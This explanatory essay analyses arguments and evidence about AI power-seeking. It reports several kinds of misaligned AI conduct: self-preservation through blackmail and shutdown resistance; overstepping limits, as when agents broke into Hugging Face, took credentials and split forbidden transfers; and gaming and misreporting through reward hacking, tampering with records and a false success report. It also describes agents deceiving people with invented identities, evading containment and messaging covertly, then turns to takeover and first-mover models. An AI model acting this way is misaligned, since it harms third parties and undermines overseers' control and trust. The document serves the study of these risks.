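An agent satisfied with every outcome but one wants protection from that outcome, while an agent satisfied with only one outcome wants a better chance of getting it. Knowing which branch has more power therefore isn't enough to predict an agent's choice if we don't know which kind of agent it is. Tarsney shows that no complete ranking of branches would be enough without more information about the agent's goals.

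The difficulty largely disappears if an agent could gain near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. With it, the agent could achieve almost anything its other options offer, so nearly every maximiser would want it, unless its prospects were already very good or the attempt required too great a sacrifice. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence is most useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, and much less useful in a world like the present one, where nobody can hope for that much power and seeking it is risky.

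One agent can have more power without others having less. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any one of them could decide the toppings. Each has complete power over the pizza without taking any from the others. But people who want different toppings and won't give way can't all have that power, and an AI that wanted a very different future from the one people want would be in the same position.

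### The kind of goal the argument needs

Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that the usual reasoning for why goals lead an AI to seek power applies only to agents whose goals are large enough to benefit from things like resources, and which will pursue those things even to extremes. An agent might not fit this description because its goal doesn't extend far enough into the future, because more resources would add little, or because it objects to the means of getting them.

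Grace's timed chess game was an example of a short horizon. A calculation shows how much difference the horizon can make. Suppose the hospital's agent could save 1,000 times as many days of waiting if it controlled the whole country's health system. Getting control would take two years, during which it would save none, but it would be certain to succeed. If the agent's concern for future results halves every $h$ months, the value of taking control, divided by the value of carrying on as before, is

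$$1000 \times 2^{-24/h}$$

If the agent's concern halves every month, this value is about 0.00006, so the agent keeps booking appointments. If its concern halves every year, the value is 250, so a maximiser takes control. The two options are equally good when the halving time $h$ is about ten weeks.

A short horizon rules out only slow ways of gaining power. An agent with a task due at five o'clock would have no reason to hide copies of itself for use next year, but it might still take an administrator's password at four and could do irreversible damage by five. Buyers also want agents that can work for months, and agents with longer horizons may well be better at such work.

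Suppose next that an agent has to decide whether to try to seize control. Let $V_{\text{now}}$ be the value of carrying on peacefully, and let $V_{\text{win}}$ and $V_{\text{fail}}$ be the values of a successful and a failed attempt. A maximiser tries only if its chance of success $p$ satisfies

$$p > \frac{V_{\text{now}} - V_{\text{fail}}}{V_{\text{win}} - V_{\text{fail}}}$$

An agent that mainly wants its own hospital's queue to be short might already have 90% of what it could ever want. If a failed attempt to seize power would leave it with nothing, the attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 90%. An agent that wants as many scans as possible, without limit, might have only a millionth of what it could have if it controlled the world's resources, so a chance slightly above one in a million would be enough.

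A modest goal therefore makes an agent less likely to seek power when the attempt might fail, but this protection weakens as the agent becomes more capable. Bostrom's agent, which wants only 32 paperclips, might already be 99.9% sure it has made them. If taking control of the world would raise that to 99.99%, and a failed attempt would mean losing the paperclips, the agent should try only if its chance of failure is below about one in 1,100. A superintelligence with no serious rivals might be that confident of success.

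In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), Carlsmith also treats the decision whether to seek power as a comparison between an agent's options. The decision depends on how good the agent's peaceful options are, as well as how likely it is to succeed in gaining power. People could therefore discourage power-seeking by improving the peaceful options as well as by making success less likely. For example, a hospital could promise to let its agent finish a project before replacing it.

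The comparison also depends on whether the agent intrinsically dislikes seeking power, a possibility Tarsney considers. He says that if nobody knew anything about an agent's preferences, a dislike of power would be no more likely than a liking for it, so the agent might still tend to seek more power overall. But developers do know something about the agents they train, and they can penalise attempts to gain power.

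Thorstad describes an agent that dislikes disempowering humanity but values some goal so much that achieving it would outweigh that harm. Suppose an agent values each scan at 1 and disempowering humanity at −1,000,000. Control of the world's factories would allow more than a million extra scans, so a maximiser would disempower humanity to get it. An absolute refusal to disempower humanity would avoid this problem, but the agent would have to recognise which actions would do so. It might refuse to seize a hospital and still accept control of one department after another when managers offered it.

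The strongest defensible claim is that an agent has a reason to seek power over people, whatever its final goal, if it consistently plans for results far in the future, would gain a great deal from more resources, has no overriding objection to taking them from people, and is likely enough to succeed. The easier it is to succeed, the less the agent needs to gain for the attempt to be worthwhile, so a very capable agent might seek power for a fairly modest goal. Goal-directed agents that don't meet all four conditions may still have a reason to keep useful options open when doing so has little downside, which could include avoiding shutdown. How many of the agents that companies build will meet all four depends on their training, which none of the theorems model.

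## What tests and incidents show about AI agents

Tests and incidents give some evidence about training, which the theorems leave out. The most informative test would compare two versions of one model, one rewarded for finishing long tasks and one trained without that reward. After checking that the two were equally capable, researchers would give both the same tools and tasks and count how often each did harm nobody asked for.

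A more capable version might do more harm only because more of its attempts succeed. A version without tools can only talk. If the tasks differ, one version may have more opportunities to do harm. Suppose the hospital's agent wrongly cancels 30 operations in a year and its oracle cancels none. The managers can't attribute the difference to the agent's goals, because the oracle never had access to the booking system. None of the studies below keeps capability, tools and tasks all the same, but some keep one or two of them the same.

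### The same model as a chatbot and as an agent

In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) kept the model and the requests the same and changed the tools. They asked two open models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, to transfer money at a simulated bank. The rules limited each transfer to $1,000 and banned splitting a larger sum into several transfers. Each model received every request once as a chatbot, once as an agent whose forbidden transfers the bank blocked, and once as an agent whose forbidden transfers went through, for a total of 1,500 runs.

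When used as a chatbot, Llama never gave advice that broke the rules, but as an agent it made or attempted a forbidden transfer in 63% of runs when the request was plain and in 85% when the request described the transfer as an internal adjustment. Mistral's rates were 0% and 76%. In one example, the chatbot refused to move $2,000 because that exceeded the transfer limit, while the agent moved it in two transfers of $1,000.

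Yu and colleagues conclude that access to tools is a main cause of unsafe behaviour. A chatbot can't make a forbidden transfer, though, so they compared what a model wrote as a chatbot with what it did when it had tools. Their abstract describes both models as perfectly compliant without tools, but Mistral gave advice that broke the rules in 18% of the requests that described an emergency. With tools, it made or attempted forbidden transfers in 18% of those requests too.

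The results don't look much like determined pursuit of a goal either. An agent determined to complete transfers should break the rules most often when the stakes are highest, but Llama broke them in only 12% of emergencies. It broke them in 82% of requests that required some arithmetic first, so many of the violations may have been mistakes. A mistake wouldn't explain the split transfer, which looks like a deliberate way around the limit.

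### Before and after training on agent tasks

In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) kept the tools the same and changed the training. They trained three open models on examples of agents doing harmless tasks on the web, then asked them to do harmful tasks, such as sharing files illegally. The table shows each model's results before and after this training.

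| Model | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2% → 22% | 24% → 62% | 32% → 8% |
| GLM-4-9B | 5% → 17% | 27% → 54% | 3% → 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% → 7% | 14% → 57% | 3% → 13% |

Hahm and colleagues call this unintended misalignment, but the results for GLM and Qwen, in the second and third rows, look more like added skill. Both models refused slightly more often after the training. Before the training, they neither refused nor completed most of the harmful tasks, presumably because they tried and failed. Llama did become more willing. Its refusal rate fell by 24 percentage points and its completion rate rose by 38, so the drop in refusals could account for over half of the increase in completions. The researchers also trained five models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on harmless coding tasks, and all five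 then carried out more harmful coding tasks and refused fewer.

In every case a person had asked for the harm, so the experiment measures how readily a model obeys and provides little evidence about whether it has aims of its own. The willingness was also easy to reverse. When Hahm and colleagues made the trained Llama begin each reply with "I can't", it refused every harmful web task, but it also completed fewer than half as many harmless ones as before. They then developed a method for finding better opening words, which greatly increased refusals with very little loss of useful work.

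*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (Dixit, 2026) comes closer to measuring harm that nobody requested. Dixit trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 1,000 examples of an agent using tools, then ran it 1,000 times in a fictional scenario where it could leak confidential information.

| Training | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 4.6% |
| Public examples of tool use | 7.3% |
| Harmless examples from Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
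| Harmless examples from Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% |
| Examples with some harmful actions | 24.9% |
| The same examples with those actions removed | 24.6% |

Training on even harmless examples of agents at work made leaks more common. But the size of the effect depended on which model had written the examples, so learning to act as an agent can't be the whole explanation. Because all the datasets contained tool use, the experiment can't show whether training on the same amount of ordinary conversation would have had a similar effect. Earlier research found that further training on harmless text can weaken a model's safety training.

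The harm was also fairly narrow. Dixit's models attempted blackmail in fewer than 3% of runs and never schemed against their overseers in a separate set of tests. The models learned by imitating examples, without any reward for success. Dixit says her results may not carry over to reinforcement learning, which is the kind of training most likely to produce goals.

Training AI agents doesn't have to make them less safe. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to make an explicit decision about safety while using tools to do tasks. The training cut harmful behaviour by up to half, and the models did harmless tasks as well as before or better.

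### Tests of shutdown and sabotage

Many other tests include only agents, so they can show that an agent will do something alarming but not how often an equally capable system without goals would have contributed to the same harm.

Thorstad describes a shutdown test in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) asked thirteen leading models to solve a series of maths problems. They counted a model as resisting shutdown if it still answered problems that came after the point where it should have stopped. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

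This resembles what Omohundro predicted for his chess robot. Thorstad accepts it as some evidence that leading models resist shutdown in some situations. But he points out that continuing with maths problems does no significant harm, and that most of the other models' results could count as evidence against widespread resistance. He also doubts that the models were given a clear request to stop and a clear reason for it. A model given two conflicting instructions may carry on with the first without valuing its own operation.

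In the best-known tests of this kind, from Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, models worked as agents in fictional companies, and some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time, but no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in the test.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe what Anthropic changed in more detail in *Teaching Claude Why*. They think the main cause of the misbehavior was a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. They suggest that in an unfamiliar setting, the model relied on what it had learned from human writing, treating the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and behaving as an AI in such a story might. In one test of sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario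 had a name other than Claude.

Their experiments support this explanation. Sonnet 4 took the harmful option in an average of 22% of runs across three tests. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar scenarios lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also explained the reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model only advised people about their own ethical problems, worked equally well. In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about admirable AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

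These results bear on the dispute about goals because they suggest that the behaviour comes from imitation rather than reward. Kutasov and colleagues found that alignment continued to improve during reinforcement learning. The results also suggest that an agent can be much safer without losing its goals. But the perfect scores are less reassuring than they seem, because Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the one in the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, yet it misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training.

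The experiments also give some support to the common objection that contrived scenarios elicit the behaviour they are meant to detect. If the model treats a test as fiction, the test partly measures what the model has learned about fictional AI, which is a good reason not to read the 96% figure as a forecast. The behaviour could still cause harm, because a real office could also have an engineer with a secret and an AI facing replacement.

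*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in new scenarios. In one, an AI worked for a company that planned an experiment on the model's capacity to examine and report its own states. The AI had objected on the grounds of the model's welfare, and the project leader had overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs. It did so secretly in 11 of them, and in one of those it reported success after disabling the important part of the experiment.

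Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs. Many of them interfered openly. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, blocked or changed the experiment without permission in 13 of 20 runs and told the team. Open interference is still a failure of control, but people can correct it because they know about it.

Even a model that secretly interfered 14% of the time would have about a 5% chance of never doing so in 20 runs, since $0.86^{20} \approx 0.05$. Lynch and colleagues also searched for scenarios that would produce failures, working mostly with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so they warn against using the rates to rank models. Gemini wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that the scenario might be a test. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, too small a difference to show whether the suspicion affected its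 behavior.

In another scenario, GPT-5.5 helped a company founder hide from his investors a $35,000 payment to himself. In another run, it helped him at first, then warned the investors after he had told it to stop. These opposite failures look more like the inconsistency Hägele and colleagues measured than the steady pursuit of one bad goal.

Rates of misaligned behaviour depend heavily on the scenario. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) reports misaligned behaviour in 22% to 98% of cases across ten versions of current models, eight of which exceeded 65%. In Lynch and colleagues' scenario, most models never secretly interfered. An average over all such tests would therefore mean very little. Real incidents at least avoid the objection that researchers wrote the scenario.

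### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI intended to keep the agents isolated from each other and from the internet.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent investigators into OpenAI to study what happened next. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company with a website where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on Hugging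 Face's servers, obtained passwords and other credentials, and copied four private collections of code. About 95% of the agents METR studied ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way, so they looked for a way to cheat. Within hours, they had worked out how to generate the answers. But they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject improperly obtained answers, so they didn't submit them. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. In fact, OpenAI wasn't using such a check, and the agents could have got full marks with the answers they already had.

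OpenAI's report describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions, which differs from METR's conclusion. In both accounts, the agents were trying to get a passing score. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's analysis and thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

The agents did gain power in the ordinary sense, because they acquired credentials, computers and access that nobody had given them. This is some of the clearest evidence so far that agents will acquire such resources when doing so seems useful for a task. METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help with the cheating and because they were inclined to help each other. Of 533 agents that were exchanging messages before the attack, more than 90% took part. GPT-4o's refusal to consider giving people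 tumours, which encouraged Thorstad, is much less reassuring after this.

Some of the agents' behaviour suggests that they were not seeking lasting power. One of the main organising agents hoped that Hugging Face's computers might be connected to its own test, and seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, which is hard to reconcile with a strong drive to keep running. When Hugging Face shut the remaining agents out, some just recorded that the credentials no longer worked, or waited. METR found that when agents tried to tamper with the records of their work, their written purpose was always to fool the automated scorer, not the people at OpenAI.

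This fits an agent with a short horizon and a limited goal. Of the four conditions for seeking power over people, the agents seem to have lacked at least the first, which is planning for results far in the future. They were able to break into a well-defended company and had no objection strong enough to stop them. A later model with the same habits and a project that lasted years would have much stronger reasons to keep what it gained.

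The investigation has limits. METR didn't examine whether the agents would have done something worse, and OpenAI says the agents broke into more of OpenAI's systems after the period METR studied. The investigators had six days with about 1,300 very long records, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading. That model had taken part in the attack, and METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it analysed. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gives her personal view in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calling the incident a major warning shot.

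### Agents that deceived real people

A second incident took place during cyber tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) quotes the institute's account of the most serious case. An agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to persuade a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also tried to get real people to run harmful code by sending them messages and files directly. The institute said it had never seen an agent target real people in this way before.

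Techdirt describes another case, in which OpenAI's agents exchanged messages about their tasks on an old German-language wiki, and some of them impersonated one of its administrators. Lynch and colleagues mention an incident that happened outside testing. After a volunteer for matplotlib, a popular software library, rejected an autonomous agent's code, the agent published an article attacking him to make him change his mind.

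These cases are evidence about the means agents use rather than their final aims. An agent that needs somebody's approval can treat that person as an obstacle, like a locked file. The hospital's requirement that a manager sign off on every change would then protect patients only if the agent never tried to deceive the manager.

Cases like these can't show how common the behaviour is, because companies run huge numbers of agents and people report the ones that do something startling. Even on ExploitGym, the 1,200 agents that exchanged messages were a small fraction of the tens of thousands OpenAI started, although many of the rest may never have found the messages.

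### Goals or poor engineering?

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio traced the incidents to how developers train models. As in his earlier work, he argues that models acquire goals by imitating human writing and through reinforcement learning. He adds that after training ends, a model keeps behaving as if rewards were still coming, and that agents with overlapping goals gain from working together. He expects such misbehaviour to become more severe as models become more capable, unless developers change how they train them.

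Techdirt objects to the claim that agents are going "rogue" because it thinks the word unhelpfully treats them like people and hides other important issues. Bengio partly anticipates this objection. He explains that when he writes that a system "seeks" something, he means only that its behaviour fits that description, and that his wording doesn't excuse the companies. But the objection is a useful reminder that people built the environment, chose the tasks and decided when to intervene.

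OpenAI's own record gives plenty of reasons to blame engineering and oversight. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. Agents in training began leaving each other messages in May. On 27 June an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were doing the same thing, and the staff decided they didn't need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal service, and investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. It didn't notice the new activity until 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

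The impossible tasks were another failure of engineering. No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Per task, an unsolved one was therefore far more likely to come up than one of the other 700:

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

This is one of the few comparisons in which the models and tools were the same and only the task differed. It suggests that removing impossible tasks would have prevented much of the trouble. It also fits Bengio's explanation, because the agents tried other methods when the obvious one failed, whereas a program with no goal would have returned an error.

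The strongest evidence for Bengio's account comes from OpenAI's review of the research model's training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, which the website didn't allow. It took control of the computer it was working on, changed the time and again received a reward. OpenAI found that cheating became more common over the training runs behind the model. In one of those runs, the agents also probed systems they weren't supposed to touch more and more often.

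Better containment alone didn't stop agents from communicating. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the service they had been using and erased their messages, but by 8 July agents had found new ways to communicate. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

However, the tendency also depended heavily on the agents' instructions and surroundings. After the incident, OpenAI gave models the same kind of tasks with the scaffold and instructions it uses in its products, which tell agents to stay within bounds. In preliminary experiments, attempts to compromise other systems could fall by a factor of more than 100. Such a large drop, in agents that kept their tools and their task, doesn't suggest a fixed determination to succeed by any means. But the result comes from the company whose products are in question, and it may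 not hold for longer tasks. Even rare failures also matter when so many agents are running. A hundredfold reduction would have left seven of the 700 attackers, and a single agent found the Hugging Face credentials that the others used.

Weak containment, unsolvable tasks and slow responses gave the agents the opportunity to attack Hugging Face, but training that rewarded similar behaviour explains why hundreds of them took it. The same weaknesses would probably have done little harm if OpenAI had been testing a predictor that returned probabilities and took no actions. That is a reasonable inference from the design, but nobody tested it by running a predictor of equal ability in the same environment.

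Reward is a less clear explanation for the cooperation. Bengio's reasoning applies to agents that could all use the same trick, and some agents that took risks for the group believed they had already lost their own chance of a score. But METR also found that agents were generally inclined to help each other. OpenAI suspects that this came from training in which agents worked together through an official channel. An agent with that habit might help with a harmful project even when it had nothing to gain.

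METR wants independent investigators to examine causes like these. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists some of the questions, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would remove its causes. OpenAI could help answer them by retraining the research model with every reward for cheating removed and checking that the new version was equally capable. It could then give both versions the same impossible tasks in a properly sealed copy of the old environment. If the new version gave up and reported that the tasks were impossible, the rewards were probably the main cause. If it looked for a way out as often as the old one, the cause would more likely be imitation, or whatever makes a model good at long tasks.

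## Would the first powerful agent gain lasting control?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face got passwords and computers, but lost their access when the company shut them out. An agent with bad goals causes a permanent loss of potential value only if it, or a group of agents, can gain and keep power over people. One reason to expect that an agent could do so is that the first very powerful agent would have an advantage over everyone else.

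"First-mover advantage" can mean reaching a capability before rivals do, attacking before they do, or locking in a position so that nobody can challenge it later. These advantages don't always go together. From 1945 until the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, only the United States had one, and it could have attacked the Soviet Union without risking nuclear retaliation. It didn't attack, and it found no way to keep its monopoly. People who worry about the first powerful AI agent think it might use its lead more ruthlessly than the United States did.

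### A decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom gave the best-known version of this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). An actor has a decisive strategic advantage if its lead in technology and other resources is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Whether anyone gets such a lead depends largely on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, compared with how long the next project takes to catch up with the leading one.

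The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, about four months before the first American satellite. If AI took 20 years to become superintelligent, a project four months behind would be at nearly the leader's level throughout, but if the change took a week, the leader would finish before the follower had started. Bostrom takes a fast transition seriously because a system that was good at AI research could improve itself and so become even better at that research.

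The leader would also have to use its lead. Bostrom thinks a human group might not, because its members could disagree, fear failure or be satisfied with what they already had. He expects these factors to restrain a superintelligence less. This step of the argument assumes that the system has goals, because an oracle without goals would have no reason to seek world domination.

Greater intelligence may also bring less power than Bostrom's argument suggests. AI Impacts points out that no machine can beat a competent person at tic-tac-toe, and that an AI could design forks far faster than people without making forks much more useful. It is unclear how much room for improvement there is in the skills that matter for taking over. In the persuasion experiments described earlier, the AI clearly outperformed elite debaters, but not by a decisive margin.

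### The case for gradual progress

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects a slower transition. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that before anyone builds an extraordinarily powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, and that this one will already have changed the world. He predicted that the world economy will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. At recent growth rates, doubling takes more than 20 years. If he is right, an agent that could have defeated humanity as it was in 2026 will appear in a world where people already use almost equally capable AI to guard their networks.

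The economist Robin Hanson, who debated the question with Yudkowsky in 2008, argues that most progress comes from many small improvements, which firms sell to each other or copy. He concludes that a project that tried to make all of them itself would fall behind the rest of the economy. Drexler's model of AI services leads to a similar conclusion, and people could use the same services to build defences.

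These are good reasons to doubt that one system will suddenly leave everyone else behind, but weaker reasons to think that others will catch up with the leader, since smooth growth can still be very fast. Christiano's own prediction ends with an economy that doubles in a year.

### What a two-month lead is worth

Suppose two projects follow the same path, with one of them two months behind. If capability doubles every four months, the ratio between them is

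$$\frac{C_{\text{leader}}}{C_{\text{follower}}} = 2^{2/4} \approx 1.4$$

This formula doesn't depend on the date, so the leader will still be 1.4 times as capable as the follower in ten years if neither changes pace.

Growth could also be hyperbolic, which means that each doubling takes half as long as the one before. This would happen if AI did the research and the growth rate rose in proportion to its capability. The leader's capability would then be $k/\tau$, where $k$ is a constant and $\tau$ is the time left before the formula blows up to infinity. The follower has two months longer to go, so the ratio is

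$$\frac{k/\tau}{k/(\tau+2)} = \frac{\tau + 2}{\tau}$$

| Months before the leader's blow-up | Ratio with steady doubling | Ratio with hyperbolic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 1.4 | 9 |

A year before the blow-up, the leader with hyperbolic growth has a smaller lead than the leader with steady growth, so small leads today are weak evidence that leads will stay small.

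Real growth would slow before becoming infinite, when it ran into a shortage of chips or electricity, or experiments that nobody could speed up. Bostrom's argument works only if the ratio becomes decisive before then and the leader acts quickly, because the follower will reach the same level two months later unless someone stops it.

It is hard to say how large a lead would be decisive. Capabilities don't add up neatly, but if they did, two followers together would outmatch a leader 1.4 times as capable as each of them, while a leader nine times as capable would outmatch eight followers. This calculation also assumes that the projects are otherwise identical. A follower could narrow the gap by copying the leader's methods, and a leader could widen it by using more computers.

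### When an economic lead lasts

In 2019, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a decisive advantage could emerge even if progress were gradual. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, works out one way this could happen. He wrote it for RAND, an American research organisation. His model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI ($x$), how widely they use it ($z$) and how much hardware they have to run it on. The leader gets a head start of between three months and two years, which then fades. When hardware is plentiful, the gaps change according to

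$$\dot{x} = \lambda_x x + \beta z, \qquad \dot{z} = \rho x + \lambda_z z$$

where a dot means the rate of change per year. Each $\lambda$ is the rate at which a gap grows or shrinks by itself. A value of −0.14, for example, means that half the gap disappears in about five years as the follower catches up. The other two terms can widen the gaps. $\beta$ measures how much developers learn from wider use, and $\rho$ measures how much better AI encourages wider use. If the leader's hospitals adopt scheduling agents first, its developers learn from more cases and improve the agents, and more hospitals then want them.

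Suppose both values of $\lambda$ are negative, so that each gap would close if nothing else happened. The lead still grows if

$$\beta\rho > \lambda_x\lambda_z$$

If both values of $\lambda$ are −0.2, the right side is 0.04. When $\beta$ and $\rho$ are both 0.1, the left side is 0.01 and the follower catches up. When they are both 0.9, the left side is 0.81 and the leader pulls away. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel.

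The lead also grows if $\lambda_x$ is positive, which represents an intelligence explosion in which better AI speeds up AI research faster than the follower can copy the results. When hardware is scarce, a lead can grow through investment instead, because the richer economy can buy more chips, which let it use and improve more AI. A chip shortage might therefore protect the leader rather than help the follower.

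Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, while in about a fifth the gaps tended to close. In the rest, the lead grew slowly, and the leader was only about 30% richer on average after 20 years. Lengthening the head start from three months to two years had almost no effect on how often the gaps closed. But it made the hundredfold gap more common, raising its share of runs from 46% to 62% when investment responded quickly.

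The "about half" figure largely reflects the values Sytsma chose to try, so it is not a forecast. He drew $\lambda_x$ evenly from the range −0.30 to 0.50, so about five in eight runs had a positive value, which makes the lead grow. These runs produced 96% of the hundredfold gaps. About 1,500 runs should have had a negative value, and only 82 of them (roughly 5%) reached a hundredfold gap. The upper end of the range is also partly a guess, based on the assumptions that half of all software progress matters for the quality of AI and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed lasts after rivals have copied what they can. The chance of a lasting lead therefore depends mostly on how likely an intelligence explosion is and on whether its benefits stay with the leader.

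He also tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. The strongest response restricted the leader's research, hardware and investment together. It prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% of cases with one. Acting earlier raised the 12% to about 25%. A follower that waits for proof that the lead is permanent may therefore act too late.

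The model applies less well to a misaligned agent than to rival countries. Sytsma assumes that AI can do all human work and that people can deploy it reliably, and he leaves out loss of control, misuse and alliances. He also stresses that a country with a much richer economy can't necessarily force others to obey. A follower with nuclear weapons, for instance, could still deter an attack. The leader in his model begins with land, power stations and an army. An agent would have to gain control of things like these, or run so much of an economy that people couldn't take back control.

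### How long leads last now

Recent AI models have led in capability only for short periods. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into one index. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Another 17 models took the lead between then and June 2026, holding it for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of these later leads, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

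Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so the time these models take to catch up with the best closed models indicates how long a capability stays exclusive. Epoch AI found that they were an average of four months behind on the same index from January to May 2026, counting an open model as caught up once its score wasn't significantly worse. The delay is six months if the open model has to score higher. In cyber capabilities, which would be especially useful for seizing power, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a delay of four to seven months for the best open model it had tested. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a delay of six to seven months in October 2026.

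If capability doubled every four months, a seven-week lead would make a project about 1.3 times as capable as its rival, a four-month lead twice as capable, and a seven-month lead about 3.4 times as capable. The competition so far looks more like what Hanson expected than like one project leaving the others behind.

But public rankings may be a poor guide to strategic power. Epoch AI counts models rather than companies. When o1 became the leader, it replaced o1-mini, another OpenAI model, so OpenAI had led for 194 days by the time o1 was overtaken. Epoch AI also counts any increase in the estimated score as a change of leader, even if the difference is within the margin of error.

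The rankings also leave out models that companies haven't released. Anthropic's partners used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix software flaws before the public could use the model. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. This head start helped defenders, but a company with worse intentions, or a misaligned agent inside the company, could have kept the flaws secret and exploited them.

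Developers can also train models to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks underestimate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Artificial Analysis (2026) keeps some of its test data private to make this harder. Its September index ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second, so the top of the field still looked competitive.

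Even a perfect ranking would leave out much of what makes an actor powerful. A company with a slightly worse model but ten times as many chips could run many more copies and might get more done. An agent's power would also depend on its access, such as whether it ran a country's power grid.

### The incentive to strike first

The belief that a lead will be decisive can be dangerous even if it is false. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between developing AI at a normal pace and speeding up by neglecting safety. In an example with invented numbers, being first is worth 100 to a country and being second is worth 40. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first, but a country that speeds up alone has an 80% chance. The added risk from speeding up subtracts 10. Each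 country therefore does better by speeding up, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had.

| Own choice | Rival keeps to normal pace | Rival speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| Normal pace | 70 | 52 |
| Speed up | 78 | 60 |

Each country does better by speeding up, whatever the other does, so both end up with 60 when they could have had 70. In such a race, neither country would want to delay an agent for several months to check its goals. Abraham and colleagues find that cooperation becomes more stable when countries think the risks outweigh the benefits of being first.

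A similar problem could arise between people and AI. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, who also co-wrote the paper on language agents, consider AI systems whose goals conflict with ours. People would have a reason to switch off or retrain such a system. The system would have a reason to stop them first, which would give people even more reason to act early. Neither side has to hate the other. With invented numbers again, and people's result first in each cell:

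| | AI leaves people alone | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People leave AI alone | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| People attack AI | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

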